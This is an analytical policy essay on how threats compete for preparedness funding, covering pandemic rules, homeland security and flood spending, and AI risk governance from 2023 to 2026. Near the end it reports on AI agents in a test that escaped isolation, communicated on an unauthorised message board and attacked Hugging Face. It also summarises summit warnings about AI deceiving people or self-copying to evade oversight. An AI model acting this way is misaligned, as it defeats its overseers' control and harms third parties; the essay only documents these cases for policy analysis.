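WHO's member states amended the regulations in 2024, and WHO (2024) sent governments the new text that September. It took effect a year later, except in countries that had rejected it, as the United States did in July 2025. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Chemical and radiological events cannot qualify, so the highest alarm is narrower than the regulations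 as a whole, which cover all hazards. WHO judged that the Ebola outbreak of May 2026 was not a pandemic emergency.

The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, which WHO calls the first of its kind. Countries cannot ratify it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic data in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

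The annex addresses the dispute over whom health security serves. In 2007 Indonesia refused to send bird flu samples to WHO because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Surveillance in a poor country may protect people in rich countries first, and the annex would give the poor country something in exchange.

Negotiators missed their first deadline of May 2026 and now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). They have not settled which pathogens the annex should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported that the September draft left open whether to include a list of pathogens and whether to exclude influenza. A list would make each country's duties clearer, but the 1951 rules also relied on one, and it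 was useless against diseases that no one had foreseen. Even if a list allowed for additions, countries could still be arguing over whether to add a new virus while it spread.

Ramakrishnan, who writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, found that some delegations saw no reason to rush. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported that a negotiator who helped shape the agreement was concerned about delay.

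In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave WHO. WHO lost its largest government donor when the withdrawal took effect a year later. Total health aid fell to $38.4 billion in 2025, 22 per cent less than in 2024 and 52 per cent below the 2021 peak, according to *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030*. The United States had provided an average of 30 per cent of the total each year between 2000 and 2024.

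These cuts make the older displacement studies a less reliable guide. Aid was growing quickly in the years studied by Shiffman and by Lordan and colleagues, and it jumped again for Ebola and COVID-19, so donors could pay for a feared disease mostly with new money. If total aid keeps falling, a new emergency is more likely to take money from other diseases, and a small average effect from the 1990s and 2000s could understate how much those diseases would lose.

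In the Ebola epidemic of 2026, WHO declared an emergency when Congo had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, whereas in 2019 it waited until more than 1,400 people had died. Despite this early declaration, Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). A week later the totals had passed 12,000 cases and 5,900 deaths, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). The death toll was more than twice that of the 2018–20 outbreak and about half that of the West African epidemic a decade earlier.

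Aid cuts may have weakened the response, but we can't tell by how much from the death toll alone. WHO called rising insecurity the greatest obstacle to expanding the response. Of the 720 deaths in the three weeks to mid-November, 452 occurred outside treatment centres, which suggests that many patients were found too late or never reached care. Congo also lacked an important threat-specific tool, because no vaccine against Bundibugyo had been approved when the epidemic began. The vaccine that health workers used in the 2018–20 outbreak was for a different Ebola virus.

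## Which threat wins a shared preparedness agenda

Terrorism, anthrax, smallpox and Ebola attracted large sums for preparation or response, while floods, masks and measles often did not. Researchers and critics have offered five main explanations: a recent disaster, public dread, a political sponsor, a supplier that depends on the sales, and voters who reward relief more than preparation. Or officials may simply have spent money where they expected the most harm. These explanations lead to different predictions, so the cases can help tell them apart.

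### Recent disasters and public dread

A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argued that the September 11 attacks were a major one. Experts had warned of large attacks for years, so the attacks added little information about the risk, but they greatly increased public and political attention. If focusing events decide which threat gets money, spending should jump soon after a disaster, go toward preparing for the kind of threat that caused it, and fall as memories fade, even if the risk stays the same.

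The money also does not have to go to the part of government that failed. After the September 11 attacks, Congress reorganised emergency management. Birkland thought emergency crews in New York and at the Pentagon had performed fairly well, and that the failures were more likely in areas such as intelligence and immigration control.

Some shocking attacks led to much less spending. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (Mueller and Stewart, 2011) gives two examples. After a suicide bombing killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon in 1983, President Reagan withdrew the troops. The bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killed 187 Americans in 1988, and investigators pursued the bombers through ordinary police work. Both attacks happened abroad and killed far fewer people than September 11, but they show that a focusing event does not always produce a large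 new programme.

Dread could draw money to a threat even without a recent disaster. In *Perception of risk*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1987) described studies in which people rated hazards on many qualities. People dread a hazard more if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and unfair to its victims. The more they dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation, whereas experts' ratings of risk followed expected deaths more closely. On this account, a smallpox attack could attract more money than ordinary flu even if no terrorist had ever carried one out.

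Survey evidence is consistent with this. *How Should America's Anti-Terrorism Budget Be Allocated?* (Stinson, Kinsey and Degeneffe, 2006) concluded that Americans would probably support more spending to protect against a chemical or biological attack. But the survey came a few years after the anthrax letters, so the answers could reflect that event as well as dread.

Friedman (2018), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, found little evidence that people want so much spent on terrorism because they overestimate how many people it kills. He asked 3,000 Americans to compare pairs of risks from a list of 100. Their judgments of which risks killed more people were fairly accurate, with a correlation of 0.82 with actual deaths, where 1 would be a perfect match. They ranked terrorism 51st for the harm it caused, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes, but third as a priority for government. They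 also ranked it second both for unfairness to its victims and for the government's duty to protect people from it.

Friedman surveyed people long after 2001, so his results can't show what Americans believed when Congress created the terrorism grants. He acknowledged that people might use these moral judgements to justify policies they already supported. Still, the results make it harder to call spending on a dreaded threat simply an error. A voter who knows that terrorism kills few people may still think that murder by terrorists deserves more government attention than a cycling accident.

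### Sponsors and suppliers

A sponsor is a politician, committee or agency that wants money for a threat and can put that money in a separate budget. If sponsors decide which threat wins, we would expect the funding to continue after public fear fades, and its distribution to reflect the sponsor's interests as well as the risk.

The terrorism grants fit the second prediction. Birkland called much of the early money "pork-barrel" spending, which legislators spread widely to please their voters. Complaints from the most likely targets later helped persuade Congress to require more attention to risk, so political pressure could also improve the distribution.

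FEMA had weaker political support than the FBI and CIA. According to Birkland, those two agencies stayed out of the Department of Homeland Security, but FEMA could not mobilise enough supporters to prevent its absorption. He did not establish that FEMA lost its independence for this reason alone, but his account fits the National Academy of Public Administration's earlier observation that emergency management has few supporters between disasters.

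The sponsor explanation can easily become circular. Any threat with a large budget must have had a supporter in Congress or the administration, so one can always find a sponsor afterwards. Sponsorship explains more when the support came before the money, or when a restricted budget kept funding preparedness for a threat after other reasons for the spending had weakened.

A supplier can also sustain funding, especially if its product has no other large market. If so, purchases should continue longest where the government is almost the only customer, as with Emergent's anthrax vaccine, and stop sooner where suppliers can sell to others, as mask makers could.

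Birkland extended the argument to counterterrorism. He pointed out that many defence contractors had begun to describe their work as homeland security, and cited the department's list of its main contractors as evidence. The list shows who benefited from the spending, but not that they caused it.

### What voters reward

Elected officials may gain more from helping after a disaster than from preparing for one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this using results from about 3,100 US counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and federal disaster spending in the three years before each election. They compared each county with itself over time, removed nationwide swings, and accounted for how the county had voted before, because presidents sent more relief to counties that had supported them.

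Relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief on average. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government completed projects within a single presidential term. Voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals, and money for shared work such as clearing debris had no measurable effect.

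Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. The statistical margin of error alone runs from about $3 to $27, and the next project might do less good than the average one. But even the low figure suggests that the government was spending too little on preparedness. From 1985 to 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, about 16 times the $195 million it spent on preparedness.

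If this explanation is right, a threat should attract more money after it does visible damage. But the explanation predicts too little preparation for every threat, so it can't easily explain why terrorism preparedness grew so much faster than flood preparedness. Healy and Malhotra attributed part of the difference to a change in priorities. By their count, natural-disaster preparedness, excluding firefighting, fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election.

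The actual drop was probably smaller. Fifty-three cents per person is roughly $155 million over three years, less than the $180 million that state and local emergency management offices received in fiscal 2004 alone. The count probably missed some grants after they moved to the new department. The finding about voters doesn't depend on this count, because Healy and Malhotra still found no reward for preparedness after excluding the 2004 election.

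*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the conclusion that voters do not value preparation. In a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent would give prevention priority over relief, and only 20 per cent preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also chose prevention. Respondents rewarded a hypothetical governor more for spending on prevention than on relief. Real ballot measures to fund prevention were as likely to pass as other measures.

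Both findings could be correct. Survey respondents learn what the imaginary governor spent, while real voters may never hear about a flood project that works. Gilens and colleagues suggested that poor publicity explains the lack of an electoral reward. Legislators may also misjudge their voters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research from 2022, they typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparation. That belief could lead them to spend too little on preparation even if voters would support more.

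Politicians may still fear blame for failing to stop an attack. Mueller and Stewart quote the journalist James Fallows, who argued that a politician calling for more counterterrorism spending "can never be proven wrong". If no attack follows, the spending seems to have worked, and if one does, the country seems to have needed more. Fear of blame could explain why terrorism escaped the usual neglect of preparation. But Mueller and Stewart doubt that politicians need to spend so much to avoid blame, because Britain, Canada and Australia spent proportionately less than half as much as the United States without obvious political penalty.

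### Were officials following the risk?

None of these explanations would be needed if officials had based their decisions on expected harm. Right after September 11, large increases were consistent with what officials believed at the time. According to Mueller and Stewart, intelligence estimates of the number of al-Qaeda operatives in the country ran as high as 5,000, and New York's mayor later recalled that security experts had expected dozens of similar attacks.

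The expected attacks did not come, and by 2005 the FBI had not found any true al-Qaeda sleeper cells in the United States. Total federal spending on homeland security still rose from $20 billion in 2001 to $75 billion in 2009. Terrorism grants to states did fall by about half between 2003 and 2005, as one would expect if officials had lowered their estimates of the danger.

Mueller and Stewart asked how much danger would justify the increase. They put the increase at $75 billion a year in federal, state and local spending, including intelligence. They calculated the benefit by multiplying the number of attacks expected each year without the extra spending, the loss from each attack, and the share of that loss the spending would prevent. They assumed that earlier security measures and a more alert public had cut the risk by 50 per cent, and that the new spending had cut it by another 45 percentage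 points. The table shows how often attacks would have to occur for the benefit to equal the cost.

| Loss from each attack | Comparable event | Attacks needed to break even |
|---|---|---:|
| $100 million | High estimate for a small attack | 1,667 a year |
| $5 billion | Upper estimate for London, 2005 | 33 a year |
| $200 billion | September 11 | 5 every 6 years |
| $5 trillion | Nuclear explosion in New York | 1 every 30 years |

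For the smallest attacks, dividing $75 billion by 45 per cent of $100 million gives 1,667 attacks a year. Mueller and Stewart sometimes say the new spending would have to stop all of them, but on their own assumptions it would stop 750, preventing $75 billion in losses. The difference doesn't change their conclusion, because nothing like 1,667 attacks a year was likely.

The result depends heavily on the worst cases. Someone who thought the yearly chance of a nuclear attack on New York was above about 3 per cent could defend the whole increase in homeland security spending, provided it cut that risk by 45 per cent. Mueller and Stewart answered that the money should then go to preventing nuclear terrorism, since most of the spending went on much smaller threats.

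Friedman's survey partly answers Mueller and Stewart. He did not dispute their costs, but his findings weaken their suggestion that public support depends on exaggerated fear, and suggest that citizens may value preventing a death from terrorism more than preventing an accidental one. Mueller and Stewart's book *Terror, Security, and Money* estimated that the increased spending would have to save nearly 11,500 lives a year to be worthwhile. If preventing a terrorist killing were worth ten times as much, the spending would still have to save about 1,150 a year, more than a third of the September 11 death toll. Differences in values could therefore justify some of the increase, but probably not all of it.

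This is weaker evidence against the preparedness grants themselves. The main terrorism grants came to almost $2.4 billion in fiscal 2005, about 3 per cent of the increase that Mueller and Stewart examined. Suppose, for illustration, that the grants would have cut the losses from another September 11 by 5 per cent, or $10 billion. They would then have paid for themselves if such an attack would otherwise have occurred about every four years. Their usefulness in floods and fires would make them easier to justify.

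Officials' risk assessments are clearer evidence against the idea that they followed expected harm. According to Mueller and Stewart, the department often scored a target from 0 to 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and from 0 to 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the scores instead of multiplying them. A site that terrorists would never attack could therefore score 80 and outrank a very likely target that scored 70 (50 plus 20). In 2010 a National Research Council committee found that none of the department's risk analysis methods, except those for natural disasters, was yet good enough to support its decisions. The department could not have reliably compared expected harms, though it might still have chosen a reasonable level of spending.

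### Five cases compared

The table compares each explanation with the five cases. "Fits" means the explanation correctly predicts who gained or lost, "fails" means it predicts something else, and "unclear" means the evidence is not enough to decide.

| Explanation | Terrorism grants, 2001–05 | Anthrax and smallpox, 2015–21 | Pandemic masks, 2010–19 | Ebola aid, 2014–16 | FEMA's immigration work, 2025–26 |
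|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focusing event | Fits | Fails | Fails | Fits | Fails |
| Dread and novelty | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Sponsor with separate money | Fits | Fits in part | Fits | Unclear | Fits |
| Dependent supplier | Unclear | Fits | Fits | Fails | Unclear |
| Voters reward relief | Fails | Fails | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Expected harm | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Unclear | Unclear |

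The most useful comparison is between masks and the anthrax and smallpox products, because the same officials bought both for the same stockpile. The 2009 H1N1 pandemic was more recent than the 2001 anthrax letters, but the government kept buying anthrax products and failed to replace the masks. Recency therefore can't explain the difference, although H1N1 may have been too mild to be a strong focusing event.

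Masks were likely to lose whether the deciding factor was dread, separate funding or suppliers' dependence on the stockpile, because flu is familiar, masks had no lasting budget of their own, and their makers had other customers. But officials also favoured preparing for anthrax and smallpox when spending the stockpile's flexible money, so restricted funds such as Project BioShield explain only part of the difference. The need to keep factories open helps explain the rest.

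Terrorism grants grew quickly after a focusing event, but by 2025 they had fallen 61 per cent despite having their own budget lines. This suggests that a separate budget line does not protect funding for a threat indefinitely. Equipment makers may have lobbied for the grants, but the evidence is too limited to judge how much influence the companies had.

Ebola aid rose sharply during the West African epidemic and soon fell, much as focusing-event theory predicts. No company had an established Ebola vaccine business to protect when the money began arriving. Healy and Malhotra's explanation is hard to apply because the people receiving the aid could not vote in the donor countries. Ebola also shows how hard it is to separate dread from expected harm, since people fear the disease partly because it is so deadly and might spread.

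FEMA's immigration work fits the sponsor explanation best. The administration had made immigration enforcement a priority before the department assigned FEMA staff to it, and no sudden disaster required the change. Expected deaths are a poor test here because immigration enforcement has aims other than preventing deaths.

### When the balance holds

Critics had complained about the division of money or staff in all five cases. The cases are useful for studying how imbalances arise, but they can't show how often dread or a powerful sponsor leads to one, because they leave out dreaded threats that governments handled sensibly and those that never received much money. A fairer test might start with a list such as Friedman's 100 risks and compare each risk's funding with its expected harm and political support.

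FEMA under James Lee Witt in the 1990s is the best candidate for a broad agency that divided its attention well among threats. Healy and Malhotra found that spending on natural-disaster preparedness, excluding firefighting, rose from $1.00 per person in the three years before the 1992 election to $1.59 before the 2000 election. In 1995 FEMA also began to let communities apply for money to reduce future damage without first suffering a disaster. But relief spending rose much faster, from $7.20 to $34.50 per person. Birkland, who admired Witt's work, acknowledged that terrorism might have received too little attention before September 11. Witt's FEMA was therefore better balanced across natural hazards than across all threats.

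The Coast Guard is another possible example, but its good performance in Katrina doesn't show whether it divided its budget sensibly among all its duties.

Feared threats attracted the most money when officials were creating new preparedness programmes. That funding lasted longer when it had political sponsors or suppliers with few other customers, although even sponsored programmes can shrink, as the terrorism grants did. Political sponsorship alone was enough to draw FEMA staff into immigration enforcement. Frequent threats such as floods and storms fared worst in the competition for preparedness money, but received far more in relief after the damage had happened.

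## How AI risk agendas widened and narrowed, 2023–2026

Governments began building agencies and rules for AI risk in 2023. By December 2026, countries at international AI summits had stopped mentioning catastrophic risk in their declarations, but Britain had raised funding for the institute that studies it, and the EU had put it at the centre of its safety code for the most powerful models. Economic growth and access to AI took over most of the summit agenda. Everyday AI harms rarely displaced catastrophic risk, and officials in London and Brussels dropped discrimination from their lists of priority risks while keeping weapons and cyberattacks.

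### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which covered both everyday and catastrophic harms. They called bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important", but singled out frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, which they thought could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or a failure of control. Their plan for further work concentrated on frontier risks, so everyday harms had little part in the programme that followed.

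Governments were more specific about catastrophe at Seoul in May 2024, although they also named innovation and inclusivity as equal priorities with safety. In the ministerial statement published with the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ministers described two severe risks. An AI system might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to propose thresholds before the next summit in France, to mark the levels at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards.

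The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no thresholds. *Leaked*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that a draft barely mentioned AI risks and that experts considered it a "wasted opportunity". In the final text, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments praised the earlier summits' work on safety and promised to keep addressing risks to the reliability of information. The United States and Britain refused to sign, and Britain complained that the text did too little on national security.

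Both endorsed the next declaration, in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. The full text, in Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never "risk" or "harm". The nearest equivalent is a remark that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important.

| Summit | Signatories | Catastrophic risk | Everyday harms |
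|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Misuse and loss of control | Bias, privacy, deceptive content |
| Seoul (ministers), 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Weapons, evading human oversight | Privacy, accountability, effects on workers |
| Paris, 2025 | About 60 countries | Praise for earlier summits only | Reliability of information, jobs, energy use |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund | None | Job skills and energy use, but no mention of harm |

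The companies' promises changed in a similar way. At Seoul, 16 AI companies agreed to publish plans for handling severe risks. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026) reported that the voluntary commitments at New Delhi included providing evidence on jobs and skills.

Paris best supports the view that everyday concerns displaced catastrophe, because jobs and the reliability of information stayed on the agenda while severe risks dropped off. New Delhi doesn't fit that account, because bias and privacy dropped off too. Each host government also chose its summit's theme, and the United States had a new administration from January 2025, so the sequence of summits doesn't show that adding topics pushed catastrophe out.

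Quarantelli expected a broader agenda to attract a stronger constituency. The New Delhi Declaration did attract three times as many countries as the Bletchley Declaration, but they agreed to much less about risk. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "thinner on binding commitments" than on investment. The earlier declarations were not binding either, so judging whether governments changed what they did requires looking at budgets and laws.

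### Britain renames its institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. On February 14, 2025, three days after the Paris summit, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new team on criminal misuse.

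The government kept the institute's work on harms that police and security agencies deal with, whatever their scale, and dropped its work on those that belong to equality law and free speech. The institute therefore still covered some everyday harms, as defined here, such as fraud and child sexual abuse images, as well as catastrophe. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports an objection from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. He said the change risked leaving "a whole range of harms" unaddressed, and pointed out that the government had earlier promised to tackle those harms through its own institute.

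The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the institute was mainly dropping a promise of future work on bias rather than taking staff off existing work.

The announcement did not mention loss of control, but the subject stayed within the institute's scope. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) still included risks from the models themselves in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. In October 2025 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute studied "risks from autonomous systems" alongside cyber, chemical and biological risks and criminal misuse, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

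The AI Security Institute kept its funding after its name changed. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the government's June 2025 spending plans allotted the institute £240 million. If that covers the four years from April 2026, as the science department's overall research budget does, it comes to £60 million a year. The institute lists more than 100 technical staff.

In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, 50% more than the 2025 allocation, and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI against biological threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to growing concern after models from OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing. A further £130 million went to AI cyber defence, according to *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+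 package* (Stan, 2026). These three items total £350 million, more than half of a package that HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also presented as a way to help British AI firms grow.

The timing fits the focusing-event explanation, because the money followed visible incidents and went mostly to the kinds of threat those incidents drew attention to. But cyber defence protects hospitals and small businesses from ordinary criminals as well as protecting the country from a catastrophic attack. The published totals don't divide the institute's budget by risk, so outsiders can't tell whether the criminal misuse team took researchers from work on loss of control.

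A reorganisation in July 2026 further separated the institute from government work on everyday harms. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the prime minister moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and brought powers over online safety and misinformation together in the culture department. The same minister no longer competed for funding for both the institute and work on everyday harms.

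The institute received more money but no legal power. In a May 2026 Commons exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, the MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that the institute's testing had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should reconsider its voluntary approach. The minister replied that some of those images were already illegal. Compulsory testing before release might help against both such images and weapons, but the institute could not impose it for either.

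### A new name and task in the United States

The American counterpart also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. He also asked it to assess foreign AI systems and to guard against burdensome regulation of American companies abroad.

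The word "demonstrable" favoured dangers that testers could already measure over a loss of control that had not yet happened. The administration was even less interested in several everyday harms. The following month, its AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's guidance on managing AI risk.

The centre's position remained insecure despite its new task. In June 2026 a House committee voted to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, which would permit spending but not provide the money (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). In July the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the standards agency took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

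### Four named risks in the EU code

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing gives them a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. In the chapter on safety and security, which covers only the most powerful models, the drafters named four risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
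- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the risks that every company must assess. The final version removed it from that list, though companies must still look for other large-scale dangers, including threats to fundamental rights. The code also has chapters on transparency and copyright. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so the code's coverage of copyright did not stop xAI from accepting the rules on catastrophe.

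The code dropped discrimination, but EU law still covers it through the AI Act's separate rules for AI systems used in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. The EU keeps everyday harms and catastrophe in one law but gives companies different duties for each. These duties are much firmer than anything agreed at a summit. From August 2026, the act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

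### Lawsuits and bills in late 2026

US state officials took the lead on harms that had already happened. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. They accused the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

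California's suit of November 16 concerned something closer to a loss of control. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. California claimed that OpenAI had endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Although the break-in was not a catastrophe, the agents had evaded oversight, a risk that ministers had warned about at Seoul.

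In these cases, state attorneys general pursued both kinds of harm against the same company within five weeks. But lawsuits are biased towards everyday harms, because plaintiffs usually need to show an injury. California, for example, could sue over a small failure of control only because one had already occurred.

The main proposals in Congress lean the other way. In December 2026, Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares what the three bills and the two lawsuits cover.

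| Action | Harms covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-state suit | Delusions, bad medical advice, suicide, violence | Seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for past harm |
| California suit | Attack by AI agents on another company | Seeks to hold OpenAI responsible for weak safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangers from frontier models | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
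| MONITOR Act | Dangers from frontier models | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Dangers from frontier models; unintended acts against third parties | Evaluators inside companies, liability, possible limits on capability growth |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act could cover harms far smaller than a catastrophe, because an AI agent that broke into one small company's computers would also have acted against a third party. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could keep tougher rules on chatbots or discrimination. None had become law by early December, and even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

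### Does talk of catastrophe distract from everyday harms?

Critics of the focus on catastrophe have long argued that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

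The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

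Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, as the table shows. The last column accounts for the large number of hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Effect of existential headlines | Clear after adjustment? |
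|---|---|---:|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 2 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1–10) | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | 2 | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | 3 | +0.11 | No |

Only the 0.42-point fall in the second study supports the critics, and it did not recur in the larger third study. The simple average of the two impact results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. A small distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a large one looks unlikely, at least from reading a few headlines.

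The experiments are weaker evidence about budgets. A participant can rate every danger as serious without having to choose between them, but an agency that hires a weapons expert may be unable to hire an expert on discrimination. Years of news coverage could also affect people differently than five headlines do.

A philosophical analysis published in 2025 tackled the same claim by breaking it into steps. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk:

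- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation
- it helps companies turn public discussion towards the future
- it leads politicians to focus legislation on future systems

The argument's second step is that these effects lead to neglect of present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for either step. They thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation for the surge in investment, and that executives owed their prominence to money and power they already had. Companies and politicians also kept responding to present harms. Google, for example, withdrew an image generator that had produced historically inaccurate pictures. Even if all four effects were real, attention to one kind of risk could increase attention to another. Swoboda and colleagues still accepted that some trade-offs exist. For instance,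 cleaning training data might reduce bias but do little to prevent a loss of control.

Much of their evidence is that concern about present harms did not fall as concern about catastrophe grew. This evidence has the same weakness as the early evidence on HIV aid, because both can grow even if one grows more slowly than it otherwise would have. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, although readers can check the argument themselves.

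A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price responded by asking why society should not care about both catastrophe and other AI harms. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He accepted that time and money are limited and thought this favoured working on both kinds of risk together. His principle is a good reason to keep catastrophe on the agenda, but it doesn't determine how much of the budget catastrophe should get.

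### The reverse effect remains untested

Both studies test whether attention to AI catastrophe reduces concern about everyday harms. Other people worry that attention to everyday harms will dilute work on catastrophe, and there seems to be no published experiment designed to test this. Hoes and Gilardi came close, because one of their groups read only headlines about immediate harms. Their article does not estimate how those headlines changed concern about catastrophe, but other researchers could calculate this from the published data.

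The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concerns about AI generally reinforce each other. It cites an experiment in which headlines about catastrophe did not reduce participants' concern about immediate harms. That result supports the argument in one direction only. Most participants already worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, so their concern about catastrophe may be easier to displace.

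The closest other evidence is about what moves people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Online searches for "AI regulation" had stayed near zero until stories about chatbots and suicide appeared in August 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want stronger rules against catastrophic risk, concluded that campaigners should use everyday concerns to build public demand for regulation.

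This is Quarantelli's political argument applied to AI, and it has the same gap. A parent who joins a campaign because of a chatbot's effect on a child may later support tests for biological weapons, or may be satisfied with age checks. The message test measured how well each topic attracted people, but not what they supported afterwards.

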